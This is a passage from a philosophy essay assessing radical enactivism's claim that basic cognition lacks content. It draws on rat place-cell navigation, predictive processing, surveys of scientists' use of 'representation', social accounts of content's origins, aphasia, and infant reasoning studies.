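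She does need to know how the cells correspond to places, because learning by trial and error which firing patterns come before which runs wouldn't help her with a run the rat had never made. This correspondence is compatible with REC, so she loses nothing by giving up the word "content". Yu and colleagues' computer model supports the same point. It produces sweeps towards the goal when an input biases cells that track direction, and these cells then shift activity across a network of place cells. Each step is causal, although the model doesn't explain where the signal about the goal's direction comes from.

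A causal description of this kind seemed to be enough for a frog. The rat is a harder case because its place cells don't serve a single response. The rat uses the same cells to run home or elsewhere, from any starting point. If one corner of the map were distorted, we would expect every journey through that corner to go wrong, whatever the rat was looking for. The failed journeys would have no movement in common. Their only common feature would be that they would all have succeeded if the arena had been arranged in a certain way, which is very close to what philosophers mean by a correctness condition.

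Hutto and Myin could answer that a car with badly aligned wheels also goes off course on every journey, yet no one says the wheels misrepresent the road. But such a car pulls to one side everywhere, whereas a map distorted in one corner should mislead the rat only there, in a way that depends on the distortion. Defenders of REC can still call this a condition of success and not of accuracy, but that reply is less convincing for the rat than it was for the frog.

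### Predictive processing

According to predictive processing theory, the brain constantly uses a model of the world to predict its sensory input. It compares each prediction with the actual input and reduces the difference, called prediction error, by revising the model or by moving to change the input. For example, someone walking downstairs in the dark feels a jolt if she expects another stair and her foot hits the floor too soon.

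Defenders of content often treat this inner model as a structural representation, because its predictions succeed when its structure matches the hidden causes of the input. Piekarski (2017), in a commentary on Hutto's *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, summarises Hutto's response, which separates the contentful predictions people make from the contentless expectations brains make. If the walker says "one more stair", she has said something false, but her leg's readiness for a stair is only a bodily expectation that is not met when her foot reaches the floor.

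Piekarski objects that predictive processing doesn't allow a clean division between states with content and states without it, because predictions at higher levels of the model shape those at lower levels. But a state with content can shape something without content, as a recipe shapes a cake. Piekarski also agrees with Hutto that having conditions of satisfaction does not by itself solve the Hard Problem of Content.

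Prediction error is a poor substitute for inaccuracy, because it is a difference between two signals inside the nervous system and can be tiny while the model is badly wrong about the world. A trainee pilot in a perfect simulator could have every sensory expectation met while she is nowhere near a runway. To call her brain's model inaccurate, we have to compare it with the world outside, so the argument again depends on whether a structural match amounts to content. *A tale of two densities* argues that it was a mistake to treat these models as structural representations, and defends an enactive interpretation of active inference, the branch of the theory that gives action a central role.

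### Imagining without words

Someone moving house looks at a sofa and imagines tilting it to fit through a doorway. She doesn't have to put this into words, and REC counts at least some imagining of this kind as basic cognition.

*Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* reports an experiment that used food to draw rats' attention to an arm of a maze they had not yet explored. While the rats rested, their place cells fired in sequences that matched the order in which the same cells fired later, when the rats ran along that arm. This suggests that a brain without language can put together a path the animal has never taken, though the recordings can't show whether the rats experienced anything like a mental image.

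REC explains failure in basic cognition as bad alignment between a creature and its surroundings. But when a creature imagines something, there may be nothing present for it to align with. Roelofs pressed this objection in *Why imagining requires content* (2018). If the woman imagines the sofa as shorter than it is, then leaves it behind for other reasons, her imagining was still wrong about the sofa. Hutto and Myin could say that she would have failed if she had tried. They could say the same about the walker who glanced at a rotten log, but the reply is weaker here because much of the point of imagining is to find out whether something would work without trying it.

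### What scientists mean by "representation"

Neuroscientists routinely say that place cells represent space, and defenders of content sometimes cite this as evidence that basic cognition has content. The strength of that evidence depends on what the scientists mean by "represent". Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation*, surveyed authors in two fields and observed that neuroscience had no widely accepted account of how a nervous system must work to represent something, and that this had not slowed research.

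The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery then ran a larger study, reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). They had 736 people complete a survey and analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read about experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures of faces. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the brain activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, processed them or responded to them.

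Large majorities in all three groups said that cognition involves representations. But when the neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether particular brain activity represented a face, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They agreed more readily that it responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them. The ratings clustered around the middle, so the average was not the result of two groups with opposite views. Whether the activity belonged to a single neuron or a whole brain area made almost no difference, and Favela and Machery found no evidence that giving the activity a function in a wider network made people more willing to call it a representation.

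The scenario that matters most for REC described a brain area that normally responds to faces but responded once to a house. Philosophers generally agree that anything that can represent can also misrepresent, but the neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this response a misrepresentation. If "represents" often means little more than "responds to" in the laboratory, scientists' use of the word is weak evidence that brains have content. But the scenarios described detectors, not maps, so the survey doesn't show whether researchers would call a rat's map inaccurate.

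Favela and Machery suggested that scientists might need to reform the concept or give it up. Richmond (2023) replied in a commentary that this conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work, and that the design of the study didn't suit it. Favela and Machery have since softened their position. Introducing a discussion with them on his podcast for The Transmitter (2025), Paul Middlebrooks said that they argue in a follow-up article that it may be acceptable for researchers to use the word in slightly different ways, and that this may even help disciplines communicate.

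### Results that would favour either side

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski proposed distorting a rat's map and measuring how much worse the rat navigates. That experiment would be more informative than any survey. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) came close to it in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. They activated a few chosen place cells while animals performed a memory task in virtual reality, and this was enough to bias the animals' behaviour. This result shows that place cells help to cause behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of the cells from the effect of their match with the surroundings.

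To do that, researchers could shift part of the map by a known amount and see whether rats missed several different goals by that amount. They could then move the wells to fit the shifted map. If the rats' performance recovered, the match between the map and the wells would explain their success. Defenders of content would gain even more from evidence that another part of the brain compares sequences for different routes, for instance when a barrier blocks the shortest one. Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether the sequences can take account of barriers, but the hippocampus seems to matter for detours. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes a study in which rats learned an environment before experimenters damaged the hippocampus in some of them. When a barrier appeared, the healthy rats switched to the next best route, but the damaged rats did not. If researchers found a mechanism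 that compares sequences, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could no longer say that nothing shows the brain using place cells as a map, though they could still deny that a match is enough for content.

Evidence that rats don't need the sequences would support REC. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal when the hippocampus isn't working, so some flexible navigation evidently doesn't depend on place cells. However, the goal in that study stayed in one place, while Pfeiffer and Foster moved the home well every day. A better test would disrupt the sequences while rats pause, without changing where each cell fires when they run. If the rats still took short, new routes to a home well they had learned that morning, they would not be using the sequences to plan the journey.

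## How could language and shared practice bring content into the world?

Even if nothing in a rat's brain is accurate or inaccurate, Hutto and Myin still have to account for human thoughts that are true or false. Since they trace these thoughts to language and the practices around it, they need to explain how creatures whose minds had no content could have started these practices, and how an infant whose mind has no content can join them. They call this task accounting for the natural origins of content.

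### A threatened circle

Some philosophers suspect that no such explanation can get started. Hutto and Myin trace the suspicion to three claims:

1. Taking part in social practices, and mastering them, requires cognition.
2. Cognition entails intentionality.
3. Intentionality entails content.

A toddler learning the word "cup" has to notice the cup, follow what her father does with it and remember how he reacted the last time she made the sound. This takes cognition, so by the second claim some of her states are directed at the cup, and by the third those states have content. She therefore had content before she learned the word, and can't have got it from learning words. The same reasoning applies to the first people who spoke.

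Anyone who wants a social account has to reject one of the claims. The first is hard to deny. A pragmatist might reject the second, since *Not thinking about the same thing. Enactivism, pragmatism and intentionality* (2025) argues that pragmatism offers reasons not to treat intentionality as a basic property of cognition. Hutto and Myin reject the third. If ur-intentionality exists, the toddler can target the cup and her father without representing either.

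That avoids the circularity, but a weaker claim would too. On Hutto's 1998 view, the toddler's states have nonconceptual content but not the propositional content that comes with language, so a social account of propositional content isn't circular. The threat of circularity therefore gives us a reason to think that infants start with something different from adult thought, but not that they start without content.

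### Three schools on one team

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, propose that three rival schools each help explain the origins of content. They take the classification from the philosopher John Haugeland, who compared the schools to the bases on a baseball field. Satne, in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, sorts the schools by where they think content begins. Neo-Cartesians such as Fodor and Millikan think individual minds have content before there are any social practices. Neo-behaviourists such as Daniel Dennett are wary of assuming that there are mental states with content, and explain content through the attributions we make to one another. Neo-pragmatists think content begins in social practice. Haugeland compared contentful states to tools and ritual objects, which are what they are only because of their place in a community's life.

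Each school's account leaves a gap. The neo-Cartesians' biological account explains directedness but, according to Hutto and Satne, not truth. Neo-behaviourists explain a person's beliefs by what others can usefully attribute to her, but anyone who attributes a belief must already have contentful thoughts. Neo-pragmatists can say that those thoughts come from growing up in a community, but then they face the problem of circularity.

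In Hutto and Satne's plan, the schools fill one another's gaps. Biology explains directedness, social practice explains how infants acquire concepts such as belief, and the neo-behaviourists' account of attribution explains what it is for a person to have beliefs. To work together, all three must give up the third claim and aim to explain where content came from.

*Content, Control and Display* (2015) agrees that we need insights from all three schools, but offers a different history. First, increasingly complex representations came to control our ancestors' behaviour, and our ancestors used external resources to support and extend that control. Their practices of interpreting one another grew out of this. If so, social practice enriched content that our ancestors already had. People who disagree about basic minds can therefore adopt much the same division of labour, so its appeal is not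 evidence for REC.

### Learning "table"

Hutto and Satne adapt an example of Davidson's to explain how an infant could get from directedness to content. A child babbles, happens to say something like "table" when a table is in front of her, and gets a reward. After enough repetitions, she says "table" when she sees a table.

As Hutto explains, an adult can teach a child in this way only because both find tables similar and the adult also finds the child's responses to tables similar. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation. One line runs from the child towards what she is responding to, another runs from the adult, and the two meet at the table. The adult therefore has grounds for saying that the child is responding to the table rather than, for instance, to the stimulation of her own nerve endings.

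Davidson thought we find the same things similar "because of the way we are constructed", and added that evolution has something to do with it. Hutto and Satne (2017) develop this remark in *Demystifying Davidson*. On their account, child and adult have inherited tendencies to target the same things, and ur-intentionality lets them attend to a table together before the child has any thoughts about it.

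The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes more sophisticated thinking to early humans who cooperated. In his account, if two people carry a log together, each has the goal of carrying it with the other and knows that the other has this goal. When something goes wrong, they reason about what each knows about the other's knowledge. Satne objects that someone who represents another person's perspective on a log seems to already have thoughts about the log, so Tomasello risks assuming what a social account has to explain.

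Satne suggests starting from three simpler capacities: a tendency to conform, an ability to coordinate with others, and a sensitivity to their approval and disapproval. On her account, a child can see that her father is pleased without inferring it from his face, and his pleasure affects her. Satne cites research on social interaction in babies as young as two months. Such interaction would be hard to explain if it required theories about other minds.

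Haugeland proposed that a community shapes its members' dispositions and then keeps monitoring what they do. A child doesn't need to represent a rule to conform to it. Suppose she says "table" when she sees a piano stool. Her father shakes his head and says "stool", and next time she hesitates. Her inherited tendencies led her to group the stool with tables, and her father has now adjusted them. Her response was wrong by his standard, whether or not such responses ever helped her ancestors survive.

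But a trained response isn't yet a claim about anything. The philosopher Michael Dummett compared a child at this stage to a dog that has learned to bark when its master approaches. Other people can use the child and the dog as extensions of their own senses, but neither has said that anything is so. Dummett thought that the child starts to make assertions only when she also acts on what others say. If her father calls out that the table is in the garden, she carries her plate outside, and she can protest if there is no table there.

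Hutto and Myin think that by then the child answers to more than other people's approval. In a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Huw Price, language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". This is the most important step, because a community can approve of a claim that is false. Suppose everyone in a village says that the well is safe, although the water is poisonous. A child who repeats this conforms perfectly but says something false. Hutto and Satne accept that content brings with it this further kind of error, which depends on how things are and not on what a community finds acceptable.

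Conformity, coordination and approval are not obviously enough to produce content. Satne makes a similar point against Tomasello, who traces objective thought to people's ability to take up the standpoint of their group. She replies that a group's standpoint is not yet independent of every perspective. The same objection applies to her own three capacities, which she presents only as a basis for later developments.

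Practices of checking might supply what is missing. Two villagers who disagree about whether the well is safe could give some of the water to a goat and agree to accept the result. If their neighbours came to disapprove of anyone who ignored such results, the community would be enforcing a standard whose results it didn't control. This would explain how a whole village could be wrong. But the test works only if the villagers can see whether the goat falls ill, and a believer in perceptual content will say that they have to see this accurately. Hutto and Myin would have to treat seeing the sick goat as a contentless response, and say that truth and falsity apply only to the verdict that the well is unsafe.

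### Could a solitary creature do the same?

Davidson used triangulation to argue that no creature can have beliefs without a language. He thought having a belief requires the concept of belief, because a believer must understand that she could be mistaken. He also thought she could get this concept only by interpreting what other people say.

The philosopher William Child objected that a single creature might provide both of the responses that triangulation compares, at different times. For example, a castaway who has never met another person might cross a stream on a fallen trunk one day and refuse to step on it the next, while remembering that she had crossed it. She would seem able to notice that her two responses differ and to wonder which was right.

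One of Hutto's two replies in 1998 was that the castaway must recognise the trunk as the one she crossed on Monday, which already requires the grasp of an objective world that the comparison is supposed to give her. This reply is hard to reconcile with his later view. If ur-intentionality allows a child and her father to target the same table without any such grasp, it is unclear why it couldn't allow the castaway to target the same trunk twice.

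Hutto's other reply was that triangulation depends mainly on recognising how *someone else* responds, which children learn to do rather late. In one version of the false-belief task, a puppet sees some biscuits and then goes away, and the children watch an experimenter hide the biscuits in a cupboard. Most three-year-olds have difficulty attributing to the puppet a belief that differs from their own. Hutto also pointed out that some apes in human care develop advanced communication that researchers don't see in wild apes. He took both findings to suggest that creatures come to recognise other perspectives by dealing with others.

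The findings make this a plausible account of how human children develop, but Child could accept this and still hold that a solitary creature might reach the same result another way. The false-belief task is also a problem for Davidson's argument. A three-year-old who fails it can still say, truly or falsely, that the biscuits are in the cupboard. If content required the concept of belief, and failing the task showed that she lacked that concept, her remark would have no content.

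Hutto and Satne avoid this difficulty by weakening Davidson's argument. They think he asks too much in requiring believers to master the concept of belief. In their version, it is enough for a creature to have adjusted to the norms of communicating with others who may see a shared world differently, as a talkative three-year-old plausibly has.

Hutto and Myin also concede, following the philosopher Christian Barth, that these considerations show that mastering a language is sufficient for having a contentful view of the world, but not that it is necessary. This is a large concession, since REC says that no creature without the right social practices has any content. Triangulation describes one route to content, and Hutto and Myin have to rely on the Hard Problem of Content to rule out others.

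### Does the Hard Problem of Content apply here too?

Hutto and Myin report that Nikolai Alksnis and Lawrence Shapiro have used the Hard Problem against REC. If covariation and biological function can't give content to one animal, it is hard to see how they could give it to two animals looking at the same table. A father's frown is just another event that covaries with his child's noises, and her sensitivity to frowns presumably has an evolutionary history. Hutto and Satne answer the charge in *Continuity Skepticism in Doubt*, which describes it as a supposedly fatal dilemma. If the Hard Problem has no solution, REC can't explain human content, but if it has one, radical enactivists lose their main reason for denying content to rats.

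Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is impossibly hard only for people who allow themselves too few resources. Their own account can draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. They justify this by what Hutto and Satne call relaxed naturalism, the view that philosophy and the sciences constrain each other without either having to reduce to the other, and that a good explanation can go beyond the vocabulary of physics or biology. The philosopher's job is to clarify the questions and combine findings from many fields into the outline of a plausible explanation.

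Drawing on more sciences doesn't answer the objection. Developmental psychologists often describe infants as representing objects. If radical enactivists accept these descriptions, they concede that content exists before language. If they restate them in terms of covariation and function, they rely on the resources they declared inadequate. Shea could also ask why relaxed naturalists may use anthropology to explain human content but he may not use the neuroscience of navigation to explain content in rats.

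Radical enactivists do have a better reply. They objected that neither covariation nor function provides the right kind of norm, and people who correct one another do introduce a new kind. Money illustrates how this can happen. A banknote is worth ten pounds because people accept it in exchange for goods, not because of its chemistry.

So it is consistent to say that a group can produce something its members could not produce alone. But a banknote is worth whatever people will accept it for, whereas a poisonous well stays poisonous however many people call it safe. The comparison with money helps show how practices could create standards, but not how those standards could concern a world independent of the practices.

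### Is there any content to explain?

In a reply to Hutto and Satne, Alex Rosenberg accepts much of this history but thinks it explains the illusion of content. He agrees that truth and meaning depend on language, and that language grew out of conventions for cooperating. But he thinks these conventions only led people to attribute content to one another, which proved extremely useful, and never gave anyone content.

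Rosenberg appeals to work on conventions by David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, and a small example in their style shows why. Food is equally likely to be by the river or on the hill. One forager sees where it is and makes one of two noises, and her partner hears the noise and walks to one of the places. They eat only if he picks the right place. If they act at random, they eat half the time. But if each tends to repeat choices that led to a meal, they will typically settle on one noise for the river and another for the hill, and then they eat every time.

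Which noise goes with which place is arbitrary, like whether a country drives on the left or the right. Covariation and reward are enough to explain the result, so by REC's own standards the noises have targets but are neither true nor false. Rosenberg thinks similar processes shaped gestures and grunts into commands, requests and finally whole sentences, and that content was unnecessary at every stage.

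Hutto and Satne can answer that the foragers have no practice of making, challenging and withdrawing claims. Rosenberg would ask how adding such a practice could make a sentence true of the world. He agrees with them that truth is not a matter of consensus, and he sees no natural process that could provide more than consensus.

Rosenberg's own position faces a serious objection. If no thought or sentence has content, then his theory is not true, and the sentences in which he states it mean nothing. He acknowledges that eliminativists need to answer this objection and says he thinks they can. Until they do, Hutto and Myin can reasonably assume that people say true and false things, and look for an explanation of how this is possible. But they must explain more than why people talk as if their thoughts and sentences had content, because Rosenberg's theory can explain that too.

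### What happens between directedness and content?

Heras-Escribano (2025) argues in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content* that radical enactivists have assumed an explanation of how language and shared practice bring content into the world, instead of giving one. On their account, biological functions provide mechanisms for recognising and conforming to others that let creatures join practices involving content. He objects that they don't explain the mechanisms in detail or make the transitions clear, and that they offer neither detailed science nor a detailed conceptual argument for the move from directedness to content.

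Olivia Sultanescu had argued that we can't fully account for the steps between primitive intentionality and content, because we can always ask how a creature crosses the gap that remains. Hutto and Satne agree, and compare the difficulty to one of Zeno's paradoxes, in which a runner must always cover half of the remaining distance first. They conclude that it is a mistake to look for a state halfway between having content and lacking it, so they don't accept Dorit Bar-On's suggestion that animals' expressive behaviour is a natural intermediate stage. They describe contentless intentionality as a platform on which people developed the practices that brought content into being.

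This is a fair answer to anyone who insists on a half-contentful state. A historian can explain how a village came to use money without finding a coin that was only half money. But she has to say what the villagers did, and Heras-Escribano is asking for something closer to that.

Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016), in *Cultural Affordances*, offer a more detailed mechanism. They also start from basic processes without content, and distinguish two kinds of affordance. An unpaved road affords walking to anyone with the right body and abilities. A red traffic light affords stopping partly because red lights correlate with stopping and partly because drivers share a rule. Children learn to respond to such things through "regimes of attention", cultural practices that repeatedly direct attention to some things and away from others. A child who grows up with these practices comes to expect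 what the people around her expect. Ramstead and colleagues propose that content exists in these shared expectations, which people's brains, tools and buildings help to sustain.

Ramstead and colleagues note that children as young as four have acquired the dominant culture's implicit biases about ethnicity, although their carers often haven't taught them explicitly. This is good evidence that children absorb expectations without instruction, but it is less clear that sharing an expectation turns it into a claim about the world. A whole family could share a bodily readiness for one more stair, and on Hutto's account that readiness can go unmet but can't be false. Ramstead and colleagues also say that people must correctly infer, at least implicitly, what others expect before they can respond to conventional affordances. If inferring means moving from one content to another, the learner needs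 content to acquire content, and the explanation is circular again.

Heras-Escribano proposes combining ecological psychology with a non-descriptive account of social norms. On such accounts, roughly, someone who says that a child used "table" correctly is doing something like approving of what the child said or holding her to a standard, rather than describing an extra fact about her. If so, there is no extra fact whose origin we have to explain, and the gap between directedness and content becomes much narrower. But Hutto and Myin may not be able to accept this solution. If calling a belief true were also a way of endorsing it rather than describing it, their view would be close to Egan's account of human beliefs, which REC has to reject.

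## Does the theory draw the line between basic and contentful thinking in the right place?

Hutto and Myin's account of human content commits them to a boundary between basic cognition and the thinking of people who make claims that others can check. Gärtner and Clowes (2017), in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*, point out that the precise limits of basic minds remain undefined. Other critics object that the boundary separates people too sharply from other animals, or that it splits an adult's mind into two parts that couldn't work together. Studies of people who have lost language, and of infants and animals who have never had it, test more directly where the boundary belongs.

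### Kinks and breaks

Evolution modifies what is already there. If our distant ancestors had no contentful thoughts and we have many, radical enactivists seem to need a sudden leap from one to the other. The philosophers Richard Menary, Robert Clowes and Dina Mendonça have raised this objection.

Hutto and Myin answer that their account has "kinks" but no breaks, meaning that contentful thinking differs from basic thinking but is continuous with it. *A twofold tale of one mind* (Myin and van den Herik, 2020) compares the origin of content to building in stone. Masons can build a house and a cathedral with much the same materials and techniques, but people can do things in a cathedral that they couldn't do in a house. Myin and van den Herik think our ancestors similarly came to make true and false claims without acquiring any special new mechanism in the brain.

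This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a gradual process can't produce a difference in kind. It leaves some discontinuity in place, as Hutto and Myin intend. In *Evolving Enactivism* they side with the psychologist Derek Penn and his colleagues, who wrote that Darwin was mistaken because the profound biological continuity between humans and other animals masks an equally profound difference in how their minds function. A critic who believes that minds, like bodies, changed only by degrees will still disagree.

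Moyal-Sharrock (2019) is such a critic in *From Deed to Word*, although she shares most of Hutto and Myin's outlook. She agrees that language is a skill that grew out of action, so she thinks the kink is unnecessary. She draws on the philosopher John Canfield, who kept a diary of how his daughter learned to speak. He holds that words develop from gestures, and gestures from ordinary interactions between parent and child. A baby's arms go up as her father lifts her. Later she raises them to ask him to lift her, and later still, after hearing "up we go" many times, she says "up". Infant chimpanzees develop gestures this way, but not words. One 11-month-old sat down in front of its mother in the posture it had learned while she groomed it, and she groomed it. Moyal-Sharrock finds no point in this sequence where something different in kind appears.

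The sequence ends with a request, so it doesn't reach the step that matters most to Hutto and Myin, which is making claims that can be true or false. It is still awkward for them, because they count any conditions of satisfaction as enough for content, and the father satisfies the child's request by lifting her. If the word "up" has content for that reason, it is hard to see why the child's raised arms and the young chimpanzee's posture don't. Hutto and Myin could say that the gestures merely succeed or fail, as a tick's drop does, but then they could say the same of the child's first words.

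Moyal-Sharrock also thinks that some animals already communicate with content. She regards vervet monkeys' alarm calls as symbols because the sounds don't resemble the leopards, eagles or snakes they warn of. Small male field crickets produce courtship calls that signal the body size of more desirable males. She takes this to show that animals are capable of false representation.

Myin and van den Herik reply by distinguishing what is specific to something from what specifies it. When it rains on Hatfield, the soil absorbs the water. This effect is specific to the rain, but only something like the judgement that it is raining in Hatfield specifies the weather in a way that could be false. They hold that a vervet's snake call is likewise specific to snakes without specifying anything. If a monkey gives the call when it sees a garden hose, *we* can say that it has signalled falsely. But the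 monkeys never question or correct a call, and their only standard of success is avoiding being eaten. Myin and van den Herik think content requires practices of talking about talk, in which people ask whether a word fits or whether a remark is true, so in their view a monkey cannot make a false claim.

Myin and van den Herik explain the crickets' deception well without appealing to falsehood. Females approach certain calls because such calls have usually come from large males, and a small male benefits from this tendency. The comparison with mortgages is less helpful, because everyone agrees that mortgages depend on lending practices, whereas the dispute is over whether accuracy depends on any practice. A rat's inner map might be accurate without one. They therefore still need the Hard Problem of Content to rule out content in animals.

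If contentful thinking requires talk about talk, small children may also be excluded from it, as they were by Davidson's requirement that a thinker have the concept of belief. A two-year-old who says "doggy gone" seems to say something true or false before she can ask whether anyone's words are correct. Myin and van den Herik think an activity's context determines whether it has content, so they could reply that the adults around the child supply the practice of talking about talk. Her remark would then have content partly because of what other people can do.

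In *Keeping cognition kinky*, a reply to Moyal-Sharrock, Myin and van den Herik defend two separate claims that the word "kink" covers. The first is that creatures with contentful thought differ importantly from those without it. The second is that this difference must be explained as more than an elaboration of earlier forms of cognition. The first claim is easy to accept, since only humans pass on and improve their knowledge over many generations, with the help of libraries and calculating machines. The second is harder to maintain, because Myin and van den Herik themselves describe the ability to talk about talk as "simply more skills". If that is all it is, Moyal-Sharrock can call it an extension of earlier forms. The substantive disagreement is about whether anything was accurate or inaccurate before language.

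### One act or two?

According to REC, when someone glances at a traffic light and judges that it is red, her basic seeing has no content but her judgement does. In a comment on Hutto and Myin's account of the origins of content, the philosopher Carl Sachs worried that this separates seeing and judging so sharply that it becomes a mystery how they work together. Mark Lance had raised the same objection to Sachs's own theory, comparing it to chessboxing, a sport in which opponents alternate between chess and boxing. But people who judge by looking don't seem to themselves to be doing two things in turn.

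Martin Weichold calls a similar difficulty the interface problem. When a woman walks to the theatre, her steps adjust to the kerb and to other pedestrians, which looks like the work of a basic mind. But she is also carrying out an intention to go to the theatre, and that intention has content. Two minds seem to be operating in a single walk, and REC does not explain how they interact.

Myin and van den Herik reply that there is only one mind, and that "the two storeys belong to the story, not to the mind." In their account, "basic" and "content-involving" describe activities of a whole person in a setting.

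Myin and van den Herik reject what they call the matryoshka model, named after Russian nesting dolls, in which each new ability contains the old one unchanged. A child who learns arithmetic, for example, can already make marks on paper. Over years of teaching she learns to make them as answers, until moving her hand to write "5" after "3 + 2" is answering the question. If the old skill has itself changed, it doesn't need a second, more intelligent process to guide it.

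Whether content is involved depends on the setting. A designer who absent-mindedly doodles a chair hasn't made a mistake, whatever it looks like. But if someone asks her what the Eames lounge chair looks like and she draws a Rietveld chair, her drawing is wrong. Myin and van den Herik similarly trace a theatregoer's intention to her history. She may have bought a ticket, marked the date in her calendar and asked a friend to come. In their view, these earlier activities make her walk to the theatre intentional, so no inner intention is needed to steer her legs.

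This deals well with the suspicion that every intelligent movement needs something to translate thought into muscle movement. It is less convincing about why, at a crossroads, a woman with a theatre ticket turns left and someone with a cinema ticket turns right. She bought the ticket in the past, so something about her now must make the difference. Myin and van den Herik allow that a plan she made earlier can explain what she does. They can add that making the plan changed her but deny that the change has content, as Myin did for the young songbird that has heard an adult sing. But that is the disputed claim about stored traces again, applied to a person's plans.

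The one-mind reply also fits poorly with Hutto's account of inner conflict. He says that the driver who heads for a bridge she knows is closed has two beliefs, one with content and one without. If she has both as she drives, her mind seems to contain the two parts that Myin and van den Herik deny. If there are only activities, it is unclear what having the contentful belief consists in while she drives in silence. Myin and van den Herik could say that it consists in what she is ready to say if someone asks. That is sensible, but it makes her belief a present disposition as well as a matter of history and setting.

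Myin and van den Herik can say that years of learning colour words have shaped how she looks at the traffic light, so that judging it to be red is one trained response. That would explain why she doesn't feel like a chessboxer. It doesn't explain why the look of the light gives her a *reason* for her judgement, which is what McDowell asked of Evans. A blow on the head might also cause her to say "red", but it wouldn't justify her judgement. Perhaps it is enough for justification that people trained as she was are usually right about colours in daylight, and that others can check. Thompson complained in 2018 that Hutto and Myin assert, but don't develop, the idea that contentful practices build on basic imagining and remembering. The 2020 paper develops it for skills such as arithmetic, but explains much less about how seeing supports judgement.

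### Thinking after language is lost

Propositional thought might need language in two ways. People might need words while they think, or they might need to have learned a language before they can think propositionally. REC's account of how content arises concerns learning, so evidence about whether people use words while thinking bears on it only indirectly.

Much of that evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who had lost most of his grammar but could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs. In *Mind over grammar*, Siegal et al. (2001) concluded from such research that people can reason in these ways without explicit grammatical knowledge.

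*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., who had global aphasia after strokes that damaged most of the brain's language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, though in writing S.A. named 24 out of 60 and P.R. named 2. The researchers showed them drawings of one character acting on another and asked whether each event was plausible. Both did nearly as well as healthy people of similar age, although they were severely impaired at matching sentences to pictures. To judge the drawings, they had to understand who was doing what to whom, which is the sort of thing a that-clause states. The language network was active in healthy people during the same task, so the paper concludes that the brain uses this network for the task but does not require it.

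In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used evidence from aphasia and brain imaging to argue that language is primarily a tool for communication and not for thought. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, goes further and takes global aphasia as evidence for Fodor's view that people think in an inner code that is structured like sentences but is not any language they speak.

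However, people with aphasia differ in what they have lost. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that people with severe grammatical problems do relatively well on reasoning tasks. Those who cannot produce meaningful language, and who score far below chance when matching single words to pictures, do much worse. The paper suggests that the first group may still have inner speech.

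This caution applies to S.A. and P.R., who did well at matching words to pictures and recognising synonyms. Their success is good evidence that a person can think about who did what to whom without using grammar, but it can't show that she could do so without any words. The failures are hard to interpret too, since a stroke that destroys someone's grasp of single words may also damage areas she needs for reasoning. Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, report that people with a degenerative disease of speech and grammar have trouble understanding other minds. The same doubt applies to this finding, because such diseases can spread beyond the language areas.

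All these people learned to speak as children and spent decades making claims and hearing them challenged. Their preserved reasoning therefore counts only against a version of REC on which contentful thinking consists in using public language, aloud or silently, at the time. Hutto and Myin don't need that version. Someone who learned to judge events with the help of words might keep that ability after losing the words. Adams's inner code would also be limited as evidence against Hutto and Myin, because people might build such a code by learning to talk.

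Siegal and his colleagues also discuss deaf children who know a grammar but still have difficulty reasoning about minds. This suggests that grammar is not sufficient for such reasoning, and it fits the idea that children need experience of conversation. But the difficulty concerns one kind of reasoning, and a child who finds other people's beliefs puzzling may still think well about objects such as cups and tables.

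### Ruling things out before speech

Infants provide a better test of what people need to develop contentful thought. In *Do babies represent?*, Rolla defends REC but accepts that evidence of representation in infants who can't yet speak would defeat its explanation of higher cognition.

The best-known evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos, infants about three and a half months old watched a toy carrot slide behind a screen and come out the other side. The researchers then cut a window in the upper half of the screen. A short carrot could pass below the window unseen, but a tall one should have appeared in it. When a tall carrot seemed to cross without appearing, the infants looked longer. Baillargeon and DeVos concluded that the infants expected the carrot to keep existing, at the same height, while it was out of sight.

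Rolla objects to inferring from a baby's surprise at a trick that ordinary perception involves representation. This inference assumes that whatever explains the baby's reaction to the trick must also be at work when nothing odd happens. He prefers to explain the longer looks by embodied habits and unfulfilled anticipation. This is a reasonable account of the carrot case, since babies see things pass behind other things every day.

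Inference by elimination is harder to explain as habit. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018) showed 12- and 19-month-olds scenes with two different objects whose tops looked the same, say, a doll and a vase. A screen hid both, and then a cup scooped one up with only its top visible, so it could have been either. When the vase came out from behind the screen, the object in the cup had to be the doll. Infants of both ages looked longer if the cup then turned out to contain the wrong object.

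Earlier in the scenes, at the moment when the infants could have made the deduction, their pupils dilated and they looked towards the ambiguous object. They didn't do this in similar scenes where they could see from the start which object was which. Adults showed much the same pattern. An unfulfilled habit can explain why infants stare at a surprising ending, but not why they respond before it.

However, there is a simpler explanation than logic. An infant might keep track of two objects and two places. Once she has seen the vase in one place, only the doll is left for the other. She could do this with something like a map and two movable markers, without any part of her thought meaning "or" or "not".

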